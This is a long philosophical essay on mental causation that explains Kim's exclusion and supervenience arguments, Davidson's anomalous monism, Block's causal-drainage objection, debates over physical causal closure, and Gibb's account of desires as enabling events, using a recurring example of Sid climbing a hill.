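# The Causal Efficacy of Intentions and Goals: The Exclusion Problem and Enactive Responses

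## What it means for an intention to cause a movement

Mental causation is the influence of mental states on what happens, as when a person acts because of something she wants, believes or intends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the everyday example of waving to greet a friend. Another example is Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to see the view from the top. A physiologist could explain the same climb without mentioning the view. Neurons fire in Sid's brain, his motor neurons release neurotransmitter where they meet his leg muscles, and the muscle fibres contract. Both accounts seem true. Philosophers disagree about how they fit together, and in particular about whether Sid's wanting to see the view does anything that the neurons have not already done.

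If Sid's beliefs and desires had no influence on his body, then on a common view they could not explain what he does. He would look like a passive observer of his own movements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* remarks that it would make little sense to hold him responsible for them. The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor said the loss of mental causation would be "the end of the world", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* repeats.

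### Three questions about a goal

Discussions of cases like Sid's often conflate three questions: whether he has the goal, whether mentioning the goal helps anyone explain or predict what he does, and whether the goal, by virtue of being a goal, makes a difference to what happens.

A person can have a goal that plays no part in causing what he does. Sid may want to see the view but be climbing only because his dog has run off up the slope. The American philosopher Donald Davidson emphasized this kind of case in 1963. A student may want to impress the teacher, and so have a reason to ask a question, but ask it only because he wants to know the answer. Davidson concluded that the reason someone acts for, as opposed to a reason he merely has, is a cause of the action. The argument is strong because, without some such causal link, it is hard to say how climbing for the view differs from climbing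 after the dog while also wanting the view.

An intention can help us predict a movement without causing it. Anyone who knows Sid's goal can predict that he will look for another path if he finds the gate locked, and that he will probably turn back if fog comes down. Prediction needs only a reliable connection, which can hold between two things even if neither causes the other. Jaegwon Kim, whose work shaped the modern problem, gave the example of a gunshot. Someone who hears the bang can predict the hole in the wall, though the sound did not make the hole.

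Explanation is more closely tied to causation than prediction is, but philosophers disagree about how closely. Kim held that a causal explanation is correct only if the thing it cites really is a cause. He called this view "explanatory realism", and Dwayne Moore (2016) sets it out in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*. If Kim is right and Sid's desire causes nothing, then "he climbed because he wanted the view" is at best a convenient way of talking. Other philosophers, including Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon, deny that an explanation in terms of reasons has to cite causes. Talk of goals explains Sid's behaviour very well, which is some evidence that his goals are causes, but treating it as proof requires first taking a side on what explanation is.

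That leaves efficacy, which means making a difference to what happens, rather than merely being present or being a useful description. The words "as a goal" are the most difficult part, because a thing can cause an effect through some of its properties and not others. When a square paperweight drops into soft clay, its shape determines the shape of the dent and its mass affects the depth, but its colour makes no difference. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of an opera singer who shatters a glass by singing the word "Break!" at a very high pitch. The word's meaning happens to fit the result, but the pitch shatters the glass, which would also have shattered had she sung "Stay!" on that note. The worry about Sid is that his intention may be like the singer's word. Some state of his brain sends his legs up the hill, and that state is an intention to reach the top, but perhaps it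 moves his legs only through its electrical and chemical properties, and the fact that it is about the top of the hill makes no difference.

### Intentions, events and properties

A goal is the outcome someone's behaviour aims at, which for Sid is being at the top with the view in front of him. An intention is the state of being settled on acting to achieve a goal. He can want the view for weeks without intending to go up, and he can form the intention at breakfast and act on it after lunch.

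Most philosophers of action think that intentions distinguish doing something from having something happen to one's body. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the patient's leg jerks up, but the patient has not kicked. According to the causal theory of action, the dominant view since Davidson, a movement is an action only if the agent's reasons caused it. In *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, Moore compares actions with sunburns. A burn from a tanning lamp may be exactly like a burn from the sun, but it is not a sunburn, because the sun did not cause it. Likewise, if a neuroscientist made Sid walk up a hill by stimulating his brain, Sid would not have climbed it on purpose, even if his strides were the same as in an intentional climb.

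This gives intentions a role, though perhaps a smaller one than it first seems. Whether a burn is a sunburn depends on what caused it, but the skin is in the same state either way. If Sid's intention mattered only in that way, it would determine whether his ascent counts as an action, while his neurons would produce the motion of his legs. Moore reaches roughly this modest conclusion in that paper. He defends the power of mental states to cause mental effects, among which he includes a movement's being an action, but not their power to cause the bare movement. Someone who thinks that Sid's legs go up the hill because of what Sid wants is making a stronger claim.

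Philosophers also disagree about how events and properties are related. A property is a feature that something can have, such as being square or intending to climb. For Kim, an event is an object's having a particular property at a particular time, such as Sid's climbing at noon. The climb may also be slow and roundabout, but those features do not make it the event it is. On this account, Sid's intending at noon and a burst of activity in his brain at noon are one event only if intending to climb is the same property as having that neural activity. For Davidson, events are particular happenings that people can describe in many ways, none of them privileged. "Sid's decision to go up" and "the discharge of such-and-such neurons" could describe the same happening, even if they differ in meaning and pick out different properties. Many later writers take a middle course. Moore (2023), in *A nonreductive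 physicalist libertarian free will*, treats a man's decision to go for a walk as one event with both neural properties and properties that belong to him as an agent, and asks which of these properties are causes.

### How the mental depends on the physical

Almost everyone in the modern debate accepts that Sid's mind depends systematically on his body, a dependence usually called supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. Kim's formulation also gives the dependence a direction, because anything with a mental property has it in virtue of a simultaneous physical property that necessitates it. In a portrait from a dot-matrix printer, for example, the dots fix the picture, so the picture cannot change unless some dots do. Similarly, if Sid had intended to stay at home, something physical would have had to be different too.

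The physical facts that fix Sid's intention may lie partly outside his skull. Davidson imagined a "swampman", an exact physical double of himself created by accident in a lightning strike, and denied that it could recognize anything or have thoughts, because it had never interacted with the things that thoughts are about. If Davidson was right, what Sid intends depends partly on his history and surroundings, so the facts that fix his intention must include those too.

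Supervenience means that the physical facts fix the mental ones, but it leaves open whether the mental ones cause anything. It is also not usually understood as a kind of causation, because causes come before their effects and are distinct from them. The dots that make up a portrait do not first occur and then bring it about.

The realizer of Sid's intention to climb is the particular physical state that makes it true, on a given occasion, that he intends to climb. Multiple realization is the hypothesis that the same mental state can have different realizers on different occasions or in different creatures. Hunger is the standard example, since a human and a shark can both be hungry although very different things happen in their nervous systems. The realizer may also change over time within one person. Sid may have wanted to see this view since he was a boy, and it would be surprising if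 exactly the same pattern of neural activity had realized that wish throughout.

Multiple realization threatens reduction, the claim that mental properties are nothing other than physical ones. If intending to climb were the same property as having neural pattern N, nobody could have the intention without N. But if Sid had the intention last year with a different pattern, N′, then he had it without N, so the two properties are not the same. Kim's answer was to identify mental properties with physical ones case by case. Sid's intention today is today's neural state, last year's was last year's, and the shark's hunger is the corresponding physical state in the shark. This is consistent, but if the cases have nothing physical in common, "intending to climb" looks less like a property that Sid shares with his earlier self and more like a concept that happens to apply to both.

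Non-reductive physicalists accept supervenience but reject reduction. Theirs is the majority position, and it is the one the exclusion argument attacks. They also have to avoid epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause mental events but mental events cause nothing. An epiphenomenalist would grant that Sid wants the view and that this desire regularly precedes his climbing, but would hold that it contributes no more to the climb than a knife's shadow contributes to the cut. Michael Pauen points out an odd consequence of this view. Epiphenomenalists usually think that the link from brain to mind could have been different, so the same neural process might have come with a longing to stay in bed, and Sid would still have climbed the hill. Non-reductive physicalists can avoid that result, because most of them hold that the neural process could not have come with a different desire,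 but they still have to explain what the desire does.

### From Elisabeth's question to Davidson's answer

The modern form of the problem descends from René Descartes, who held that bodies are substances extended in space that cannot think, that minds are thinking substances with no extension, and that each acts on the other. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask him how this was possible. She observed that one thing moves another by pushing it, and that the result depends on the kind of push and the shape of the pushing surface. Pushing requires contact and shape requires extension, and Descartes had denied that the mind has either. He proposed that mind and body interact at the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain, but Holly Andersen objects in *Mental Causation* that giving the interaction a location does not explain how it works. Physicists have since abandoned the idea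 that all causation is pushing, which somewhat weakens Elisabeth's objection, but a later puzzle does not depend on that idea. If two minds were exactly alike and neither was located in space, it is hard to see what would make one of them, rather than the other, the mind that moves a particular person's body.

Physicalism, the view that everything is physical or depends wholly on the physical, removes the difficulty by denying that there is a second, immaterial substance. The identity theorists of the 1950s, such as J. J. C. Smart, held that mental processes are brain processes, so Sid's intention moving his legs is no more mysterious than his brain moving them. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that mental states are multiply realizable, and many philosophers came to want a physicalism that did not reduce the mental to the physical. This changed the question from how an immaterial thing could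 move a body to how a mental property could matter to what a physical thing does.

Davidson's anomalous monism (1970) was the most influential attempt at such a physicalism. It rests on three principles: some mental events cause physical events; wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair; and there are no strict laws about the mental. A strict law has no exceptions, though it may be probabilistic. "People who intend to climb a hill climb it" is not strict, since someone with that intention may twist an ankle, and Davidson thought that only physics could provide laws that nothing outside their scope can disrupt. Sid's intention causes his legs to move, so by the second principle a strict law covers the two events. By the third, that law cannot be about intentions, so it must apply to the intention under some physical description. Any event with such a description is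 a physical event, so Sid's intention is a physical event. This does not imply that there is a general formula for translating talk of intentions into talk of neurons, and Davidson denied that there is one. His argument therefore seemed to allow for mental causes without reducing the mental to the physical.

Ted Honderich in 1982 and Ernest Sosa in 1984 were among those who raised the main objection to Davidson's account. Fleecy pink slippers keep feet warm because they are fleecy, and their color is irrelevant. On Davidson's account, the law that connects Sid's intention with his moving legs is stated only in terms of physical properties. The event therefore seems to move his legs only because of those properties, and its being an intention seems as irrelevant as the slippers' color. Davidson replied in 1993 that this objection misunderstands causation. He argued that events simply cause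 other events, and that how anyone describes them makes no difference to what they cause.

Most philosophers have found Davidson's answer unsatisfying, with some reason. He is right that redescribing an event does not change its effects. But however we describe the paperweight, its mass affects the depth of the dent and its colour does not, and a theory of causation ought to account for that difference. Once it does, we can ask which features of Sid's intention affect his legs, and anomalous monism does not guarantee that being an intention is one of them.

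### The demand on later accounts

The dispute after Davidson was about how Sid's intention could be distinct from any lower-level process without being redundant. If the intention is identical with the firing of certain neurons, it causes whatever they cause, but it is not distinct from them. Treating it as something over and above the neurons makes it distinct, but then it seems redundant, because the neurons seem to be enough to cause the movement. Kim made this point in 1989 with the example of a climb. He argued that if a physiological event suffices for the climbing, the climbing should occur whether or not the belief and desire do, and that the belief and desire are therefore irrelevant.

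Not everyone accepts the demand. Kim eventually gave up the first half for states like intentions and settled for identity, though he worried that such a reduction "all but banishes the very mentality it was out to save". The psychologist Daniel Wegner gave up the second half, at least for conscious willing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that nonconscious processes produce conscious intending and are what actually cause our actions. Davidson rejected the demand on different grounds. He accepted that Sid's intention was a physical event, but saw no sense in asking which of its properties moved Sid's legs.

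## The exclusion argument, step by step

Jaegwon Kim turned the worry about redundancy into an explicit argument, which he developed mainly in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). According to *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* (Raatikainen, 2018), philosophers usually credit the original argument to Norman Malcolm, who used it in 1968 to argue that reasons could not be causes of action. Kim thought that giving up mental causes would mean giving up both agency and knowledge, since perceiving, remembering and reasoning are causal processes too, so he concluded that mental causes have to be physical.

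### Six premises

Suppose that Sid's intention to reach the top makes his right leg swing forward. Six claims bear on the case, and many physicalists would accept each of them on its own:

1. Mental causation: mental events sometimes cause physical events, and do so by virtue of their mental properties.
2. Distinctness: mental properties are not identical with physical properties.
3. Supervenience: anything with a mental property has it in virtue of a simultaneous physical property that necessitates it.
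4. Closure: a physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
5. Exclusion: an event with one sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, unless the two overdetermine it.
6. No systematic overdetermination: mental and physical causes do not regularly overdetermine what people do.

The swing of the leg is a physical event with a cause, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, say activity in Sid's motor cortex. By distinctness, the intention is not that activity, so the swing has two causes. By exclusion, this is possible only if the two causes overdetermine the swing. According to the last premise, that is not what ordinarily happens when people act, so the premises cannot all be true.

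Closure, which physicalists usually defend by citing conservation laws and the success of neuroscience, guarantees a physical cause but leaves room for another cause beside it, so it does not by itself make the intention idle. The exclusion principle removes the second cause. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim (2005) is not quite consistent about what closure rules out. He writes that closure precludes Descartes's interacting souls, and a page later that closure by itself does not exclude nonphysical causes of physical events. The later remark is correct for the principle as he words it.

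The wording of exclusion matters in two places. The phrase "at the same time" allows for chains of causes, so Sid's decision at breakfast and his neural activity at noon can both suffice for the swing of his leg if the decision leads to the neural activity. The principle must also rule out every other cause, including partial ones. Otherwise, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a non-reductive physicalist could easily avoid the argument's conclusion by saying that the intention is a real but insufficient cause of the movement.

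The derivation did not use supervenience, so giving up supervenience alone does not resolve the conflict. Giving up any one of the other five premises leaves a consistent set, and each choice corresponds to a recognizable position.

| Premise given up | Resulting position | What happens when Sid climbs |
|---|---|---|
| Mental causation | Epiphenomenalism (or parallelism, if physical events do not cause mental ones either) | His neurons move his legs, and his intention moves nothing |
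| Distinctness | Reductive physicalism | His intention is a physical state and has that state's effects |
| Closure | Interactionism | Some movements in his body lack a sufficient physical cause, and his intention helps to produce them |
| Exclusion | Compatibilism | His intention and his neurons both cause the movement, without overdetermining it |
| No systematic overdetermination | Acceptance of double causes | His intention and his neurons are each enough for the movement, every time |

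Kim thinks only one of these choices is open to a physicalist who wants to keep mental causes. He takes closure and supervenience to be commitments of physicalism itself and exclusion to be a general constraint on causation, which leaves distinctness as "the only negotiable item".

### From one thought to the next

A physicalist might concede that neurons alone move Sid's legs but hold that his mental states still cause one another. On this view, when Sid finds the gate locked, his wanting to see the view from the top causes his decision to look for another path. Kim's supervenience argument, an extension of the exclusion argument, is meant to rule out this position.

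Let M be the property of wanting to see the view, and M* the property of deciding, a moment later, to look for another path. P is the physical property on which M supervenes on this occasion, and P* is the physical property on which M* supervenes. "M causes M*" is short for "an instance of M causes an instance of M*". In the diagram, the arrows stand for causation and the vertical lines for supervenience.

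```
M  --->  M*
|        |
P  --->  P*
```

Stage one starts from the claim that Kim wants to refute:

1. M causes M*.
2. M* has a physical base, P*, whose presence is enough for M* to be present.
3. So M can cause M* only by causing P*.

Stage two then applies exclusion to P*:

4. M also has a physical base, P.
5. P causes P*.
6. M and P are distinct, and they do not overdetermine P*.
7. So either M or P is not a cause of P*.
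8. By closure, P* must have a physical cause at the time of M, so P stays and M goes.

If M does not cause P*, then by step 3 it does not cause M* either. Sid's wanting the view then affects neither his legs nor his decision.

Step 3 is the surprising one, because it turns a claim about one thought causing another into a claim about a thought causing something physical. Kim motivates it with a principle he calls Edwards's dictum, after the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, who held that God re-creates the universe at every moment. If Edwards was right, nothing exists at one moment because of anything earlier. Kim replaces God with the physical base. In the version that Moore quotes, "vertical determination excludes horizontal causation". The vertical relation is P* fixing M* at a single time, and the horizontal one is M bringing about M* over time. Moore illustrates the idea with one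 frame of a cartoon. The lines on the page determine that Bugs Bunny is eating a carrot, whatever the previous frames showed and whoever drew them. Similarly, once P* is present, Sid has made his decision, whatever he wanted a moment before.

In stage one, Kim does not apply the dictum in its strongest form, which would leave M with no bearing on M*. He thinks the tension disappears if M causes M* by causing P*, and he gives everyday examples of causing one thing by causing its base. Changing how beautiful a painting is requires changing the paint, and relieving a headache requires doing something to the brain.

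In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Ned Block (2003) doubts that there was any tension to begin with. He observes that a non-reductive physicalist expects every property above basic physics to have both earlier causes and a simultaneous base. These do not compete as explanations, because P, the base of M, produces P*. The cartoon supports his view, since its lines determine what the picture shows, but they are on the page because somebody drew them. Earlier events look irrelevant only as long as we do not ask where P* came from. Block still accepts step 3, and he can do so consistently, because it needs only the modest claim about paintings and headaches, so the argument does not depend on Edwards's dictum.

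Kim supports step 5 by reasoning that P is enough for M, and M is by hypothesis enough for P*, so P is enough for P*. He adds that without P, M would not have occurred, and without M, neither would P*. This second argument is weaker, because Sid's desire might have had a slightly different realizer, so M could have occurred without P. But few non-reductive physicalists would deny that the physical base of a mental cause has physical effects, and Block also grants the step.

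The result is a single causal process from P to P*, with mental properties supervening on it. Kim does not deny that wanting a view is regularly followed by looking for another path, or that this regularity is lawful. He compares it to the relation between two successive shadows of a moving car. One shadow reliably follows the other because the car casts both, not because the first causes the second.

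### Properties and events

In *The “Supervenience Argument”*, Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reconstruct Kim's argument line by line and point out that step 8 is unnecessary. Step 5 already establishes that P is a cause of P*, so exclusion eliminates M without closure. This makes it harder to reject closure while keeping supervenience, a position in the table that some emergentists hold. They escape the original argument but not this version, because M's base, P, already provides the physical cause that closure would have provided.

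Their main objection concerns step 6. Distinctness is a claim about properties: wanting to see the view is not the same property as having a certain pattern of neural activity. Exclusion is about events, so Kim must also assume that instances of different properties are always different events. They are on his own theory of events, but on Davidson's a single event can be both Sid's wanting the view and the firing of his neurons. Without Kim's assumption, the remaining steps imply that M and P are one event, by exclusion, because they cause the same effect at the same time without overdetermining it. Davidson would welcome this conclusion. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that Kim begs the question against any non-reductive physicalist who identifies mental events, though not mental properties, with physical ones.

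Marras and Yli-Vakkuri also doubt that the assumption fits with exclusion. If killing and murdering are different properties, Kim's theory of events seems to make Brutus's killing of Caesar and his murder of Caesar two events. They happened together and had many of the same effects, but they did not overdetermine those effects, since there could have been no murder without a killing. Exclusion therefore implies that they were one event. Kim could reply that only some properties constitute events. He does draw such a distinction, but Marras and Yli-Vakkuri complain that he never explains how to tell which properties those are.

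I think the objection succeeds against the argument as Kim words it, but it does not show that Sid's intention has effects in virtue of its mental properties. As the case of the warm slippers showed, we can ask which of an event's properties are responsible for its effects even when we agree that there is only one event. Kim can restate his argument in terms of properties, as Block does from the start. But he then needs an exclusion principle that is much less obvious than the original, that if an event has an effect in virtue of its physical properties, it does not also have that effect in virtue of its mental properties.

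### Two bullets

Two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, collects examples of this kind from Kim's papers, including a fire started simultaneously by faulty wiring and a lightning strike. Nobody finds it absurd that the death or the fire has two sufficient causes. A defender of mental causation might therefore say that Sid's climb also has two sufficient causes, his intention and his neural activity.

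Kim gives several reasons for rejecting this proposal. Double assassinations are rare, but the proposal would give every action two sufficient causes, which he calls "at best extremely odd". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Schiffer made the same complaint, saying it was hard to believe God was "such a bad engineer". Kim also argues that the assassination model does not fit, because the bullets travel along separate paths and either assassin could have fired alone, while Sid's intention depends on the neural activity that is supposed to be the other cause and so has no separate path to his leg. If it did have a separate path, it could presumably have moved his leg without any physical cause, contrary to closure.

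These reasons are in tension. Two sufficient causes for every action would be incredible because two unconnected processes would have to reach the same muscle at the same instant every time anyone moved. But if the neural activity necessitates the intention, their occurring together is no coincidence. The intention's dependence on neural activity, which makes the two-bullet model inappropriate, therefore also removes most of what was odd about having two causes.

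It also raises a doubt about exclusion. Raatikainen quotes Kim as calling the principle "virtually an analytic truth", and it does sound like one in the cases of the assassins and the lightning, where two sufficient causes would have to be independent. But Sid's intention and its base are not independent, so such cases don't directly support the claim that one of them must be excluded as a cause. Beakley accuses Kim of moving between a weak principle for which he has evidence and a much stronger one that his argument needs. Kim's defence of the strong principle relies on the metaphor that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal work for the mental one. This suggests a fixed quantity of work, as when one person digs a trench and leaves nothing for another to dig. Block replies that if causation depends on causal laws, and there are causal laws at more than one level, we cannot add up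 the work in this way. The metaphor fits better with Kim's later view that a cause must produce its effect through something like a transfer of energy.

### Functional reduction

Kim's solution is to give up distinctness wherever he can. This requires a different kind of reduction from the one philosophers had mostly debated, which Ernest Nagel developed in the 1950s and 1960s. On Nagel's model, reducing psychology to neuroscience would mean finding laws that pair each mental property with a physical one. Multiple realization is a serious obstacle to finding such laws. Kim objects that they would prove little even if we found them, because an epiphenomenalist could accept that pain always accompanies a certain brain state and still deny that pain causes anything.

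His alternative, functional reduction, has three steps. The first is to define the mental property by its causal role. To be in pain, for example, is to be in some state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes wincing, distress and a desire for relief. The second is to find the realizer, the state that plays this role in a given kind of creature or in one person at one time. The third is to identify each instance of the mental property with the instance of its realizer, so that the mental instance has exactly the realizer's causal powers.

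Intending to climb might be defined as being in a state that typically results from wanting something at the top and believing one can get there, and that typically leads to walking uphill and to trying another path if the first one is blocked. If neural pattern N plays that role in Sid today, then his intending to climb today is just his having N. His intention moves his legs because N does. Exclusion no longer applies, since there is only one cause. Multiple realization is no obstacle either, because Kim identifies intentions with neural states case by case.

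Kim concedes that if the realizers of pain differ physically, they differ in their causal powers, and pain in general lacks the unity that scientists expect of a natural kind. He says this makes pain causally heterogeneous, not impotent. On Block's harsher reading of Kim, functional properties are properties in name only. This seems fair to me. Functional reduction gives Sid's particular intention its effects, but leaves "intending to climb" with no causal powers that all climbers share.

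The method does not work for everything mental, either. Kim thinks that intentions and beliefs can probably be defined by their causal roles, but that the felt qualities of experience, or qualia, cannot. He argues that one person could conceivably have the same experience when seeing grass that another has when seeing a tomato, even though both sort, name and react to things in the same way. If that is possible, the causal role does not determine what the experience is like. Kim prefers this argument to the better-known one about zombies, creatures physically identical to us but with no experience at all, because it assumes less.

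By Kim's own reasoning, qualia have no effects. When Sid sits down because his knee hurts, his brain state makes him sit, and the way the pain feels makes no difference. Later in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim tries to limit this loss. He argues that the similarities and differences between qualia show up in behaviour and can be reduced, and that these are what matter for cognition. To pick ripe berries, Sid needs ripe and unripe ones to look different to him, but it does not matter which look goes with which. Kim calls the resulting position physicalism "near enough". It preserves the causal role of goals but not of feelings, and a goal such as getting rid of a pain may not be separable from how the pain feels.

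### Do causal powers drain away?

The supervenience argument does not depend on M being mental. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri remark that it works equally well for biological, chemical or aesthetic properties, so long as they supervene on physical properties and are distinct from them. Being a gene and being a heart seem to meet both conditions. So if Sid's intention does not move his legs, then for the same reason his heart may not move his blood in virtue of being a heart.

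Block turns this into an objection. Sid's mental properties supervene on his neurological properties, those on biochemical ones, those on atomic ones, and those on the properties studied by particle physicists. If exclusion removes the causal powers of each level in favour of the one below, all causal power drains down to the lowest level, and only the properties of basic physics cause anything. That is hard to believe, and there may not even be a lowest level. When Block was writing, physicists were discussing whether the particles they called elementary had smaller parts. If matter is divisible without end, with new properties at every level, exclusion seems to imply that nothing causes anything.

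Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that his client owes no damages because physicists haven't settled whether matter has a lowest level, and until they do, it remains an open question whether cancer has ever killed anyone. Block argues that the lawyer would have a point if exclusion were true, and since we wouldn't take him seriously, exclusion must be false. He denies that endless divisibility is just another far-fetched possibility that would make almost any belief about causes look shaky, like the world having begun five seconds ago. Only a sceptic would raise that possibility, he says, whereas endless divisibility is a scientific hypothesis, and people who believed in it before the atomic theory had no trouble establishing what caused what.

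Kim had anticipated the problem in *Mind in a Physical World*, and his reply distinguishes levels from orders. In his usage, objects are at different levels, with Socrates above his cells and his cells above his molecules, while the properties of a single object can be of different orders. Socrates's goodness supervenes on his honesty and courage, but all three are properties of Socrates. In the same way, Sid's intention and its neural base are both properties of Sid. The supervenience argument therefore moves causal power from one of Sid's properties to another, not from Sid to his molecules. Large objects keep causal powers that their parts lack, so a boulder can still flatten a fence even though none of its molecules can.

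This reply does not meet the objection, because Block's argument never required causal powers to pass from Socrates to his parts. Socrates himself has neurological, biochemical and atomic properties, so exclusion can move the causal power of his pain down through properties that all belong to him. Kim seems to have recognized this, since he grants, in a passage Block quotes, that "there still is the problem of intralevel causal exclusion".

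His further answer relies on what he calls micro-based properties. An object has a micro-based property if it consists entirely of parts that have certain properties and stand in certain relations to one another. To be water, for example, is to consist of hydrogen and oxygen atoms bonded in a certain way. Kim holds that such a property is identical to the arrangement of the parts. If so, the arrangement cannot exclude it, just as neural pattern N cannot exclude Sid's intention if the intention is N. Causal powers would drain from Sid's unreduced mental properties into his physiology and stop there, because his physiological properties are arrangements of smaller things.

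This is a much better answer, but it works only where the identities hold, and multiple realization threatens them just as it did in the case of the mind. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, but both are rigid, and Block argues that the same law of motion applies to both because they are rigid. Temperature seems to be one thing in a gas and another in a solid. Kim usually responds to such cases by splitting the property, so that rigidity in crystals and rigidity in glass are two different properties. Block asks what justifies this, apart from the wish to save the argument, since physicists use a single law for both.

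Kim replied the same year in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), where he also revised the argument. A defender can add that closure is plausible for the physical world as a whole but not for biology or chemistry taken separately. For example, radiation can make a cell mutate, but it is not a biological cause. An exclusion argument that relies on closure therefore cannot be repeated at every lower level. But the version in which P is a cause simply because it is the base of M relies instead on supervenience, which holds at every level.

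Hearts and genes are in much the same position as intentions. They keep their causal powers if they are identical with physical arrangements, but multiple realization casts doubt on that identity. A muscle heart and a plastic heart can both move blood because they are pumps, and different arrangements of atoms can realize a pump, just as they can realize an intention to climb. Anyone who is confident that being a pump makes a difference to the blood therefore has a reason, unrelated to minds, to doubt exclusion.

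## Is the physical world causally closed?

The exclusion argument also relies on closure. The case of the mutating cell showed that biology is not closed, but physics is widely thought to be. In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau (2005) argues that if physics is closed, scientists discovered this empirically, and it does not follow from the meaning of "physical".

### How strong the principle has to be

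Philosophers state closure in many ways. *The Causal Closure Principle* (Gibb, 2015) compares eleven versions, most of which belong to one of the types below.

| Version of closure | What it leaves open | Use in the exclusion argument |
|---|---|---|
| Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause | A mental link in the chain between that cause and the event | Too weak |
| The same, but the physical cause must be immediate | A mental cause alongside the physical one | Works if exclusion is true |
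| Physical causes fix the chances of every physical event | Which of the possible outcomes occurs | Works if exclusion covers chances too |
| No physical event has a non-physical cause | No non-physical causes at all | Makes exclusion unnecessary |

The dualist philosopher E. J. Lowe pointed out the weakness of the simplest version. Suppose that activity in Sid's brain causes his intention, which then causes his leg to swing. The brain activity is a sufficient physical cause of the swing, because it starts the chain that leads to it, but the intention is still an indispensable link. Papineau rules out this case with the word "immediate". Kim's phrase "at that time" does the same by requiring a physical cause at the moment when the intention is supposed to be acting.

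The ban on non-physical causes has the opposite fault. Anyone who grants it has already granted that an intention distinct from everything physical has no physical effects, and Lowe complained that no one could argue for it without assuming what the dualist denies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers do not endorse it, because it appears to exclude the mental causes that non-reductive physicalists accept as well as the dualist's. The exclusion argument therefore needs one of the two middle versions. The version about chances also requires a change to Kim's exclusion principle, which covers only sufficient causes. It would need to be reworded so that once one cause has fixed an event's chances, no distinct cause affects them.

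"Physical" also needs a definition. If it means whatever current physicists recognize, closure is probably false, since they are likely to discover new kinds of cause. If it means whatever an ideal future physics contains, nobody yet knows what closure means. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) took physics to be the science of whatever categories turn out to be needed to explain the behaviour of matter. That risks making closure trivial, because a mental force that moved matter would count as physical. His later suggestion, to count as physical anything that is not essentially mental or biological, is better. Closure then means that we can identify a sufficient cause for every movement of Sid's leg without using mental or biological categories, which could turn out to be false.

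### The case from the history of science

Papineau's historical account shows why closure does not follow from the conservation of energy. Many people assume that it does, and Papineau once thought something similar.

Descartes believed that the universe conserves the total of each body's mass multiplied by its speed. Speed has no direction, so a mind could steer a particle in the brain onto a new path without changing the total. Leibniz held that the universe instead conserves kinetic energy and momentum, and momentum does have a direction. He also held that bodies change velocity only when they collide. In such a world, earlier physical quantities determine all the later ones, and minds cannot affect them. Leibniz accepted this without identifying the mind with the brain. He concluded that God had arranged for minds and bodies to stay coordinated without affecting each other.

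Newton's physics again left room for minds to move matter. Gravity moves bodies without a collision, and Newton's followers added magnetic and chemical forces, and eventually forces peculiar to living and sentient bodies. The discovery of energy conservation in the nineteenth century did not exclude these forces. When two bodies fly apart, their mutual attraction slows them down, and the kinetic energy they lose becomes potential energy, which can later become kinetic energy again. A mental force could work the same way, as long as it gave back whatever kinetic energy it took. Papineau thinks such a force would therefore have had to obey a deterministic law. This worried Victorians who hoped that the will was spontaneous, but it did not rule out mental forces.

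Papineau's positive evidence for closure comes mainly from biology. His 2001 essay "The Rise of Physicalism", as reconstructed in *Physical Determinability* (Gibb 2015), gives two arguments. The first is that forces that seemed special have turned out to be combinations of a few basic physical forces, so any others probably will too. The second is that physiologists should have found any special forces inside living bodies by now, but those who looked closely at nerves and cells found only familiar physics and chemistry. He judged that closure had been "fully established by over a century of empirical research".

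That seems too strong. The evidence counts heavily against a vital force operating in every living cell, since biologists have studied cells in great detail. It counts less heavily against an influence that appears only when a whole person decides something, because no one has yet traced all the neural events behind a voluntary movement. Defenders of closure reply with what Gibb, in *Defending Dualism*, calls the no-gap argument. Scientists have explained many physical events without needing a non-physical cause, and the gaps that remain do not seem to require a mental one. Kim adds that a physicist faced with an unexplained event would look for an undiscovered physical force and would never consider a non-physical one. He is probably right, but this describes how physicists search for causes and is not further evidence for closure.

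Some dualists would dispute the claim that there is no mental energy. W. D. Hart proposed a "psychic energy" that converts into physical energy without changing the total amount of energy. One could object that energy is physical by definition, but Lowe (2000) warned in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* that this could reduce the dispute to one about words.

Gibb argues that even if energy is conserved and all of it is physical, closure does not follow without two more premises. The first is that nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some. C. D. Broad apparently denied this, since he suggested that mental events prompt transfers of energy between physical events without transferring any themselves. The second is that a non-physical event could help determine a physical effect only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in a physical system or by redistributing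 it. Gibb rejects this premise in her own theory of mental causes.

### Enabling without pushing

Gibb's theory relies on the view that things cause effects by exercising powers that their properties give them. A rock breaks a vase because the rock is hard and fast-moving and the vase is fragile. In another case, a barrier protects the vase, but someone presses a button that blows the barrier up just before the rock arrives. The vase breaks, and it would not have broken if nobody had pressed the button. Pressing the button removes the barrier but does not act on the vase, and an absent barrier has no powers to exercise, so Gibb concludes that pressing the button did not cause the breaking. She calls it an "enabling event". This pattern is called double prevention, because one event prevents another from preventing an effect.

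Gibb thinks desires work like the button. In her example, Kate wants to keep still, but she wants more strongly to raise her arm and flick a hair from her eye. A neuron fires that is disposed to make her arm go up. Her desire to keep still would have prevented the movement, but her stronger desire blocks that desire. The stronger desire acts only on another mental event. It exerts no force on any neuron and transfers no energy, but without it her arm would have stayed down.

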